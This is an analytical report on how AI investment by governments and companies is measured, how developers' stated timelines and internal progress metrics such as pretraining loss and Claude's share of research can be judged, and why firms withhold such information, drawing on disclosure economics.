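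A site that is still a scaffolding yard may yet be built on, since a large data centre takes years. Whether the pledges are empty or just slow is the question in Capacity's headline, and a public announcement doesn't help answer it. No one is clearly responsible for the job total, because it combines the jobs that several companies hope to create, with different construction dates.

Governments don't always spend the money they announce. In August 2024 the UK's newly elected government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, and said its predecessor had announced them without budgeting for them. In June 2025 the same government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Adding the two Edinburgh announcements together would give more than £1.5 billion, but that total includes the £800 million project that was shelved.

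### China

China publishes a national budget, but outsiders can trace little of it to AI. Recorded Future compiled partial figures from the accounts of the national science foundation and three institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from a national AI research programme's project notices, though those for 2019 were unavailable. It also found that the two bodies supervising nearly half of the country's state key laboratories had budgeted $327 million. If every laboratory received the same amount, about 29% of that money would go to information technology.

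The result is a low-confidence estimate that central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research, roughly the same as the $2.8 billion that American civilian agencies label as AI. Because much of the estimate rests on partial accounts and equal shares, it is reliable for little more than the order of magnitude.

More money seems to flow through government guidance funds, which central, provincial and city governments set up to earn a return while supporting official priorities. These investment funds mix public and private money. A study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, found that such funds had put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Recorded Future converts this into $16.7 billion a year by spreading the whole sum over 2013–2023, when most of the deals took place. It warns that the study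 defined an AI firm very broadly. A Georgetown University database covers investments in only 2,100 Chinese AI companies.

State bank financing makes China's AI spending harder to estimate. In January 2025, Bank of China announced at least 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) of financial support for the AI industry over five years. In March, a planning agency announced a guidance fund that would seek to raise the same amount over twenty years for AI, quantum science, energy and other fields. Spread evenly, the bank's plan comes to about $28 billion a year, and the fund to about $7 billion a year, only part of it for AI. Most of the bank's support may also be loans that have to be repaid, with only a small part subsidy.

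Adding Chinese funds together can count the same money more than once. Two state-backed investment companies created a national AI fund in January 2025 with $8.2 billion of registered capital, so adding that sum to the founders' own capital counts part of their money again. Including broad infrastructure plans can also inflate the total. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), which summarises a CNN report, mentions a $560 billion plan for "information infrastructure", a category that can include much besides AI.

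### The Gulf funds

The Gulf states' sovereign funds, which invest oil and gas wealth, have become important backers of American AI. The best-known vehicle is MGX, which the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up in 2024. It joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in launching Stargate and has invested in several frontier developers.

Mubadala and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund publish their total assets in annual reports, but these don't show how much they have put into each private company. Both funds also file quarterly lists of their American listed shares with the SEC, as large investors must. Those lists would include a stake in Nvidia but not one in OpenAI, which is private. Even an S-1, the filing a company makes before going public in the US, names only the larger shareholders, generally those with more than 5%.

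Where governments don't publish figures, outside trackers estimate them from press reports and announcements. Global SWF estimated that in 2025 Mubadala invested $12.9 billion in AI and digitalisation, the Kuwait Investment Authority $6 billion and the Qatar Investment Authority $4 billion. "Digitalisation" could include ordinary data centres and software, so each figure is probably closer to an upper limit on the AI investment that trackers could find than to the fund's total AI investment.

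International tables list much of this money under the United States. Stanford HAI's country figures measure the investment each country's companies attract, whoever the investor is. Saudi Arabia appears with $2.0 billion in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates is not in the top fifteen. When MGX buys shares in OpenAI, the purchase counts as private investment in the United States, although MGX is neither American nor private in the usual sense.

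### How deal databases produce a national total

No statistical office collects data on AI investment across countries, so most comparisons use commercial databases of deals. Stanford HAI uses one from the data company Quid. Stanford HAI's total for private investment covers venture capital, private equity and similar financing for AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. This total reached $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, up 127.5% from 2024. A wider measure that includes mergers, minority stakes and public share offerings reached $581.7 billion.

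A few very large deals dominate private AI investment. OpenAI's $40 billion round made up nearly 12% of the 2025 total and was more than three times China's total. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts mega-deals at about 73% of global AI investment value. It also shows how much one entry can distort a regional figure. Infrastructure accounted for 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% in the data for the EU's 27 member states.

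Deals of unknown size appear to count as zero in the total. The database has 5,505 private deals for 2025, 324 of them with no disclosed size. Stanford HAI's average of $66.5 million is the total divided by the other 5,181. Most of the missing deals are probably small, since billion-dollar rounds tend to attract attention, so omitting them is unlikely to change the ranking of countries.

Companies' internal spending is a much larger omission. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* notes that the data exclude listed companies and any company's internal spending on research, wages or infrastructure. If Google, Alibaba or Tencent builds a data centre with its advertising income, the total does not change. The total may also include some firms that don't belong in it, because the database identifies generative AI firms by keywords and industry tags.

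### The United States against China

In the most quoted comparison for 2024, private AI investment was about $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, or nearly 12 to 1. The figures for 2025 are $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion, or 23 to 1. Much of the change in the ratio comes from a few American funding rounds.

Adding Chinese state money lowers the ratio by an amount that depends on how much the state and private figures overlap. Recorded Future notes that the private data probably include some investments by guidance funds. If the figures don't overlap, China's total for 2025 is $29.1 billion, made up of $12.4 billion in private investment and $16.7 billion in state money. If the state figure already includes all the private investment, the total is $16.7 billion.

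| Measure | United States ($bn) | China ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2024 | 109 | 9.3 | 12 |
| Private investment, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
| 2025 with guidance funds, no overlap | 285.9 | 29.1 | 10 |
| 2025 with guidance funds, greatest overlap | 285.9 | 16.7 | 17 |
| Private investment, 2013–2025 | 757 | 132 | 6 |
| 2013–2025 with guidance funds, no overlap | 757 | 316 | 2.4 |
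| Forecast AI capital expenditure, 2025 | over 320 | up to 98 | 3 |

Adding the $5.9 billion of American public awards from 2024 would barely change the 2025 rows. The guidance-fund average is the weaker input because it ends in 2023 and depends on the NBER study's broad definition of an AI firm.

The London think tank Chatham House compares Chinese and American AI investment using figures that measure different things. It puts Chinese investment, set to reach $98 billion in 2025, beside $110 billion in reported private investment in the United States, which makes the two countries look almost equal. The Chinese figure matches a Bank of America forecast of capital expenditure on AI, more than half of it from government. The American figure is close to what private companies raised from investors in 2024. A better match for the Chinese figure is the forecast in Recorded Future that American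 AI capital expenditure would pass $320 billion in 2025.

On that basis, the United States spent a little over three times as much. This ratio is more useful than 23 to 1 for judging who can train the largest models, because capital expenditure buys compute and a funding round may not. However, it compares two forecasts from the first half of 2025, and American companies pay more for some inputs and have access to better chips.

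### Checking from above

Large data centres are hard to hide, so outsiders can check some of this spending without seeing a budget. Such checks are most needed in China. Published estimates of its total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The biggest tenant files no annual report with American regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange. Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 individual facilities and estimated that China's data centres of every kind have a capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States.

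In November 2026 Epoch AI published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The researchers used commercial satellite images to identify the cooling units on and around the buildings. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. One of the campus's three zones had so few cooling towers that it probably contained no powerful AI chips, so the researchers left it out. The other two had four finished buildings with room for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

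The site appeared to be running, because there was water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghosting around the fans, a sign that they were turning. The researchers concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.

Cottier and Bye then had to infer which chips Horinger contained. Using estimates of Huawei's sales and assuming four months between sale and use, they calculated that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in performance, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the computing power of the central estimate. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

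However, a single campus is a poor proxy for a country. Horinger had used about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold, so most are elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to estimate the national total by counting chips in the same unit, and expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps its own credible estimate.

The site also suggests how much spending deal databases miss. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its data-centre directory, puts the capital cost at $6.4 billion, and its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives $8.4 billion for another campus in the same region. Together the two cost more than the $12.4 billion of private AI investment that Stanford HAI records for all of China in 2025, although construction may have taken longer than a year.

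The dollar figures are weaker evidence than the power estimates. Present and projected costs at both sites all work out at about $38 million per megawatt, so they seem to be estimated power multiplied by a standard rate. They would therefore not reflect a discount, a subsidy or free land. The images also do not identify who paid, and Epoch AI says only that the chips at the VNET site are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance.

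The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite imagery as one of several layers of independent verification. That seems right for public spending too. A photograph is enough to raise doubts about a government's announced data centre if the site is still a field two years later, but confirming what the government spent on a completed one still requires financial records, such as invoices.

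### Secrets, definitions and missing counts

Governments and funds leave some of these gaps on purpose, often to hide their spending from rivals. American intelligence budgets and the Gulf funds' private stakes are the clearest cases, and Chinese military AI is probably another. Better calculations will not recover these sums, and satellite images can show only the part spent on buildings.

Definitions are a separate problem that publishing more documents would not solve. The Pentagon and Bloomberg Government could differ sixfold on how much AI spending the same unclassified 2021 budget contained. The US-China ratio for 2025 can be 23 or about 3, depending on the definition used. An analyst can therefore exaggerate or play down a rival's effort using published numbers.

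Much government spending on AI is neither secret nor disputed, but nobody adds it up. Researchers found more than 20,000 transactions by China's guidance funds, even though the funds look like a state secret from abroad. EU governments know what they spend on AI research better than the Commission does, and the Pentagon began listing its own AI projects only after Congress ordered it to. Stanford HAI's figures for British contracts omit Northern Ireland because its procurement system has no interface through which researchers can download the data.

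## What developers reveal about their timelines

Developers talk more freely about their timelines than about their funding. Their executives discuss when AI will match human scientists in interviews and essays, but no auditor examines what they say. The table lists some of the best-known statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Speaker | Date | Expectation | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
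| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | Forecast |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Forecast |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 | Target |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI that builds its own successor "may be only 1–2 years away" | Forecast |
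| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI within two to three years | Forecast |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | November 22, 2026 | An "avalanche" of advances in basic training methods "as soon as 2027" | Forecast |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | November 25, 2026 | "Minimal AGI" before 2028, with a probability above 50% | Forecast |

DeepMind founders Hassabis and Legg define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports Legg's provisional estimate for minimal AGI, which only has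 to manage the mental tasks that people can typically do. Both men could be right even if their kinds of AGI arrive years apart.

Altman called his dates internal goals and said OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet them. He announced no test for either goal, so OpenAI can largely decide what counts as an intern.

None of the seven statements is a schedule, meaning a plan with chips reserved and a start date for training. Companies mostly disclose schedules when securities law requires them to describe their business. SpaceX, for example, named Grok 5 in its S-1 while the model was still in training.

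Forecasts also tend to sound more certain as people repeat them. In his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Five months later, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. A 2025 Transformer article, *We need to know what's happening with AI*, then described AGI by 2026 as the timeline that Amodei "predicts".

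### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a measurement of its pace in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a perfect model would score zero.

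GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

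In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a developer would get from a loss of 0.76 to Pachocki's window in five or six months, compared with around three years at the old rate.

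Much therefore depends on whether the faster rate lasts. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suspects in *gw's Shortform* that it reflects a backlog. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the model it released around March 2026 combined two years of research. The steep fall would then end once OpenAI had used up the delayed improvements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before, which fits this explanation. The models released since the bend cover less than a year, which is too little to rule out a backlog.

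The flat stretch also shows a weakness of the measure, because OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A rival who saw only the loss figures in December 2025 would have thought that OpenAI had made no progress.

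Changes in how a model splits text into tokens can also distort the comparison. Suppose two models predict a piece of code equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one splits the code into 100 tokens and the other into 95, their average losses per token are 0.91 and 0.96. OpenAI switched to a larger token vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the figures don't, they probably understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

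Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, because the test text comes from OpenAI's private code. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the text private, since a published test would soon end up in training data. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that it is.

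Anthropic's chief science officer responded twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development. The two curves are better for following each company over time than for telling which is ahead, because scores depend on the tokens used and the test text.

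### How much research AI leads

Anthropic had already published a different measure of pace in September 2026, when it estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% in early spring. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026).

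The scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. AI leads a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. For the estimate, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

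The 26% is Claude's share of the work, which is a poor guide to how fast the work is going. Suppose staff lead 100 tasks a week and Claude takes over 26 of them. If staff time was the bottleneck, the company could now finish up to 35% more. But if staff lead 74 tasks and Claude adds 26 minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, Claude still leads 26% of the work, yet progress has hardly changed. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly calls the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does.

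Even a reliable productivity figure would not settle how fast AI development is progressing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, Anthropic's estimate implies a fortyfold gain, while Redwood guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anyone who uses Anthropic's internal figures to predict a date has to choose between these estimates, which differ by a factor of eight.

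METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered a staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

METR then got much closer access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, in order to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that an outsider saw the evidence, though they can't judge it for themselves. They also know that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

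In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to provide more access of this kind by embedding evaluators from several organisations and letting them monitor measures such as the 26%. It also expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate a slowdown, so a forecast that assumes the present pace could be wrong because of a political decision.

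### Google DeepMind's index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that the internal index it uses to track its models' capabilities had risen steadily and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

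The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two accounts may be compatible, though only Google has the data to settle this. AI could be keeping the index on its old trend as further gains get harder, or helping Google release models more often without making each one much better.

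Outsiders can at least measure released models. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three of its four metrics showed the change, and the exception came from a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. But as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues, public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up the work inside a laboratory.

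### Released and internal models

Public tests also miss the newest models. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Before October 6, a researcher who tested only released models would have underestimated what OpenAI could do.

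The gap may have been fairly short. gw guesses that the model behind one of OpenAI's major mathematical results was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. If that model also produced the October manuscripts, customers could use it or a model with the same pretraining within about six weeks, since GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by November 18. But four days later, OpenAI published its loss chart, which included another internal model with an even lower loss.

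METR sensibly left that model out of its calculation. It plotted the other models by release date, which comes some time after training, so adding an unreleased model at its evaluation date would have made the recent fall look steeper than it was.

The public can lack information about a model even after its release. Transformer notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published the safety test results. The same article quotes Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to disclose advanced capabilities closer to when they notice them. Speakers who give a date therefore need to say whether they mean when a capability exists inside the company or when anyone else can use it, but they often omit this.

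### How far to believe a stated date

A developer that is raising money benefits from predicting that advanced AI is near, because investors pay more for profits they expect soon. Google DeepMind gets most of its funding from Google's advertising, but its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg give timelines about as short as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, so fundraising can't fully explain the short timelines. The leaders of all three laboratories may still share an enthusiasm that helps them recruit.

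Legg's forecast is also unusually old. At the end of 2011, more than two years before Google bought DeepMind, he kept his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with an average date of 2028. That is better evidence of sincerity than any statement made during a funding round, although a forecast sincerely held for fifteen years can still be wrong.

For many years, OpenAI had a more direct interest in when AGI arrived, because a clause in its agreement with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. From October 2025, the agreement required an independent panel to confirm any declaration of AGI. The clause appeared to end about six months later, in late April 2026, according to Willison.

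In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 filing that Claude's share of the company's code contributions was above 90% in September, so the prediction came true at Anthropic, perhaps up to a year late. The effect on research may be smaller than it sounds. Redwood Research guessed in a post that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that an eightfold rise in code output almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

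Developers who give vague dates are hard to prove wrong. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances "could conceivably" come as soon as 2027, a claim that no outcome in 2027 would disprove. Vague dates are also convenient for developers because regulators might act ahead of a firm date for a dangerous capability. Developers still sometimes warn regulators about capabilities they think could arrive soon. In 2025 Google warned that Gemini could reach a critical level of cybersecurity risk in the "next few months". Such warnings deserve more weight than dates for AGI because they concern a specific capability that the company can soon test for.

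American law gives companies another reason for caution when they first sell shares to the public. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, if they label the forecasts and add meaningful warnings. But this protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Buyers can also sue over a materially misleading statement in an S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

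A forecast in an S-1 can be wrong without being illegal. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because events contradict it, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Suppose a company wrote that it expected an automated researcher by 2028, but its own research managers had advised that 2032 was more likely. Leaving out that advice could make the company liable even if its chief executive believed the earlier date. Lawyers therefore have good reason to leave such dates to essays written long before the offering and keep them out of the S-1.

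### Judging by behaviour

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by watching what developers, investors and governments do. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when AGI was close enough for a huge engineering project to reach it within a few years, a stage they called the "runway". Before the runway, more money helps little because researchers don't yet know how to divide the problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. Once they know how, a government that notices might suddenly spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project and become much less open.

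Levin and Maas argued that the behaviour of insiders was a "fairly strong signal" that the field had not reached the runway. Almost no leading laboratory had presented a full engineering plan for AGI, and there were no credible rumours of a secret state project. No laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each had a research budget above $10 billion a year. Levin and Maas reasoned that if anyone had a convincing plan, at least one of those companies would have been paying for it.

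By that standard, the signal has changed. Levin and Maas estimated that a Manhattan-scale effort would cost about $80 billion a year, or roughly $100 billion at today's prices, and thought the private sector could not afford it. Anthropic alone expects about $450 billion of its commitments to fall before the end of 2030, which is over $100 billion a year.

Heavy spending on AI is weaker evidence that insiders expect AGI soon than it would have been in 2020, because AI companies now have large revenues. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that insiders expect AGI soon. In 2020, the chance of such heavy spending might have been 90% if they did and 10% if they didn't, so seeing it would have raised the observer's estimate to 69%. Now that customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year, the chance of heavy spending might be 60% even if insiders don't expect AGI soon.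 If the other figure is still 90%, the same spending would raise the estimate only to 27%. These probabilities are invented, but the direction of the change is not in much doubt.

Spending can also understate what a developer believes. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought all the compute his forecast might justify and revenue came even a year late. A prudent company therefore spends less than its leader's best guess implies. Government behaviour remains clearer evidence, since ministries don't have sales that could explain their budgets. The Pentagon's contracts of up to $200 million per developer are far smaller than anything Levin and Maas would call a sprint, though they noted that a state might secretly support private companies.

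Data-centre completion dates also limit how soon a developer can release a model. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw. If a developer's next large model depends on a new site that opens in January 2028, pretraining will probably not finish before April, and further training and testing come after that. A promise to release the model in February would not be credible. Construction delays would push the release back, and they might be visible in satellite images before the company announces them.

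But a site's opening date doesn't show how well the developer will use the chips. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of each unit of compute. If that continues, a capability that seems to need the 2028 site could arrive earlier on chips the company already has.

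## Why companies and states withhold this information

Throughout the summer of 2026, Anthropic knew how much cash it had and the public did not. According to one argument from economics, companies should eventually disclose such information. If sellers can prove the quality of their products for free, the seller with the best product will do so. Buyers then assume that every silent seller has something worse, so the second-best seller gains by disclosing too, then the third-best, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derived it for a salesman who may conceal facts but cannot misstate them, and Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year.

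Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each company knows its own value. If all of them stay silent, investors pay the average, 50, so every company worth more than 50 does better by publishing its value. The remaining silent companies are worth 25 on average, so those worth more than 25 publish too, and the cut-off falls to 12.5. The cut-off keeps halving until almost every company has published. Investors who follow this reasoning adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that a silent company has very bad news.

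### Where the argument breaks down for AI

Unravelling, in which companies disclose even bad news because audiences would assume worse from silence, happens only if disclosure doesn't hurt the company, the audience can check the information and is sure the company has it, and the company knows which news its audience will like. AI funding meets some of these conditions, but timelines meet hardly any.

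Outsiders can assume that a developer knows how much money it has, but it may not have a date in mind for AGI. In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed that doubt about whether a company has information to disclose is enough to stop unravelling. Suppose half of the companies in the example have no information about their own value. Investors will then pay about 41 for a silent company, because it may have nothing to disclose. Any informed company worth less than that stays silent, even though publishing would cost it nothing.

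Claims about funding are also easier to verify than claims about timelines. An auditor can confirm how much money a laboratory has, but nobody can confirm that it will build an automated researcher by 2028. A laboratory with poor prospects can announce the same date as one with good prospects, so investors learn little from these announcements and have no reason to value a laboratory less for not making one.

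Companies may also stay silent because they are unsure what their audience wants. *Silence is Safest* (2018), a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, the CLS Blue Sky Blog, discusses this motive. A frontier developer's investors, regulators and rivals can all read the same web page. Disclosing a large cash reserve and an early date for powerful AI would please investors, but it might alarm regulators and lead rivals to spend more.

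Perhaps the biggest difference is that a developer's investors don't depend on public disclosure. An investor about to put in $10 billion can refuse to pay until the company shows its accounts, so the whole unravelling can happen in a private meeting. Members of the public aren't buying anything at that stage, so they have no money to withhold, and their suspicion doesn't lower the share price.

### A fixed cost of disclosure

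Disclosure can also hurt a company financially. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a 1986 paper, defines proprietary information as information that reduces the present value of a company's cash flows when the company discloses it. A cloud company that learned how much Anthropic paid its other suppliers could hold out for the same price. A rival that knew Anthropic's token volumes and computing costs could estimate how low to set its own prices so that Anthropic would lose money by matching them.

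In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the unravelling argument. Take the same companies, worth between 0 and 100, and suppose that publishing costs each of them c. A company worth x that publishes is left with x − c. If every company worth less than x stays silent, the silent ones are worth x/2 on average, and investors pay that much for them. For the company exactly at the cut-off, the two choices are equally good:

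x − c = x/2, so x = 2c

Everyone below 2c stays silent. A cost of 10 therefore silences 20% of companies, a cost of 40 silences 80%, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. (In the original model, which Zhu presents in *Verrecchia (1983)*, both prices also include a discount for risk.)

If publishing costs 10, companies worth up to 20 stay silent, twice as many as are worth less than the cost. A company worth 15 would keep only 5 if it published, but investors pay 10 for any silent company, so it stays silent. Investors pay a fair price on average, but at a cost of 40 they can't tell a company worth 5 from one worth 75.

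Verrecchia later found that companies withhold more when their information is less precise, a result discussed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001). Suppose companies know their value only roughly, so their best estimates are spread evenly from 25 to 75 instead of from 0 to 100. A disclosure cost of 10 now leads 40% of them to withhold, because a company with good news has less to gain by disclosing it.

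Developers say more about their timelines than about their money, which is the opposite of what that reasoning implies. But the model covers only statements that outsiders can check, which excludes essays about AGI. The training schedule is the part of a timeline that outsiders could check, and developers rarely publish it.

### A rival who reacts

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every company the same amount. In a race to develop advanced AI, the loss from disclosure depends on how rivals use the information, and the leader may lose the most.

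Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies this problem for laboratories that discover something dangerous about their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it launched a project to help defenders patch them. Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. Competitors still learned from the warning that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws.

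In Ding's model, a laboratory with evidence of a danger can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves that the danger is real but not how advanced the laboratory's research is. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. Confirmation of the danger makes rushing riskier for the rival. But advanced laboratories find dangers more often, so the warning is also evidence that the laboratory is ahead, which would make catching up worth more to the rival.

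Suppose that 60% of the laboratories with evidence are advanced, a share we call q. The rival gains by accelerating only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the laboratory is advanced, a threshold that Ding calls u. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1. A warning is worth 2.3 to the laboratory that gives it, partly because defenders may then prevent an accident that would hurt the laboratory too. Preparing the warning reduces the laboratory's payoff by between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely.

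A laboratory warns if the benefit exceeds the preparation cost plus the loss it expects from the rival's reaction. The table shows what laboratories with evidence would do at different rates of acceleration.

| Rival accelerates after a warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Share of warnings from advanced laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 23% | 23% | 60% |
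| 25% of the time | 15.5% | 20.5% | 53% |
| 50% of the time | 8% | 18% | 40% |
| 75% of the time | 0.5% | 15.5% | 5% |
| Always | 0% | 13% | 0% |

If the rival never accelerated, 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would then want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose 3 and gain 2.3 by warning, so it would never warn. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories equals the rival's threshold only at 50%, so the rival is then willing to accelerate sometimes and not at other times.

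Ding's general formula gives the same answer. The rival accelerates after every warning only if the benefit of warning is at least 3 + (1 − q) × u × (3 − 1) ÷ (q − u), which is 4.6 here. Below that, the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning is the benefit divided by 4.6. The benefit here is 2.3, so the probability is one half. Advanced laboratories therefore warn 8% of the time and the others 18%, although both have equally good evidence of danger.

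In this model, rewarding laboratories for warnings also intensifies the race. If the reward raises the benefit from 2.3 to 3.45, both kinds of laboratory warn 50% more often, at rates of 12% and 27%, but the rival also accelerates more often, after 75% of warnings. Advanced laboratories still issue 40% of the warnings, so someone who studied only the published warnings would not notice that the race had intensified.

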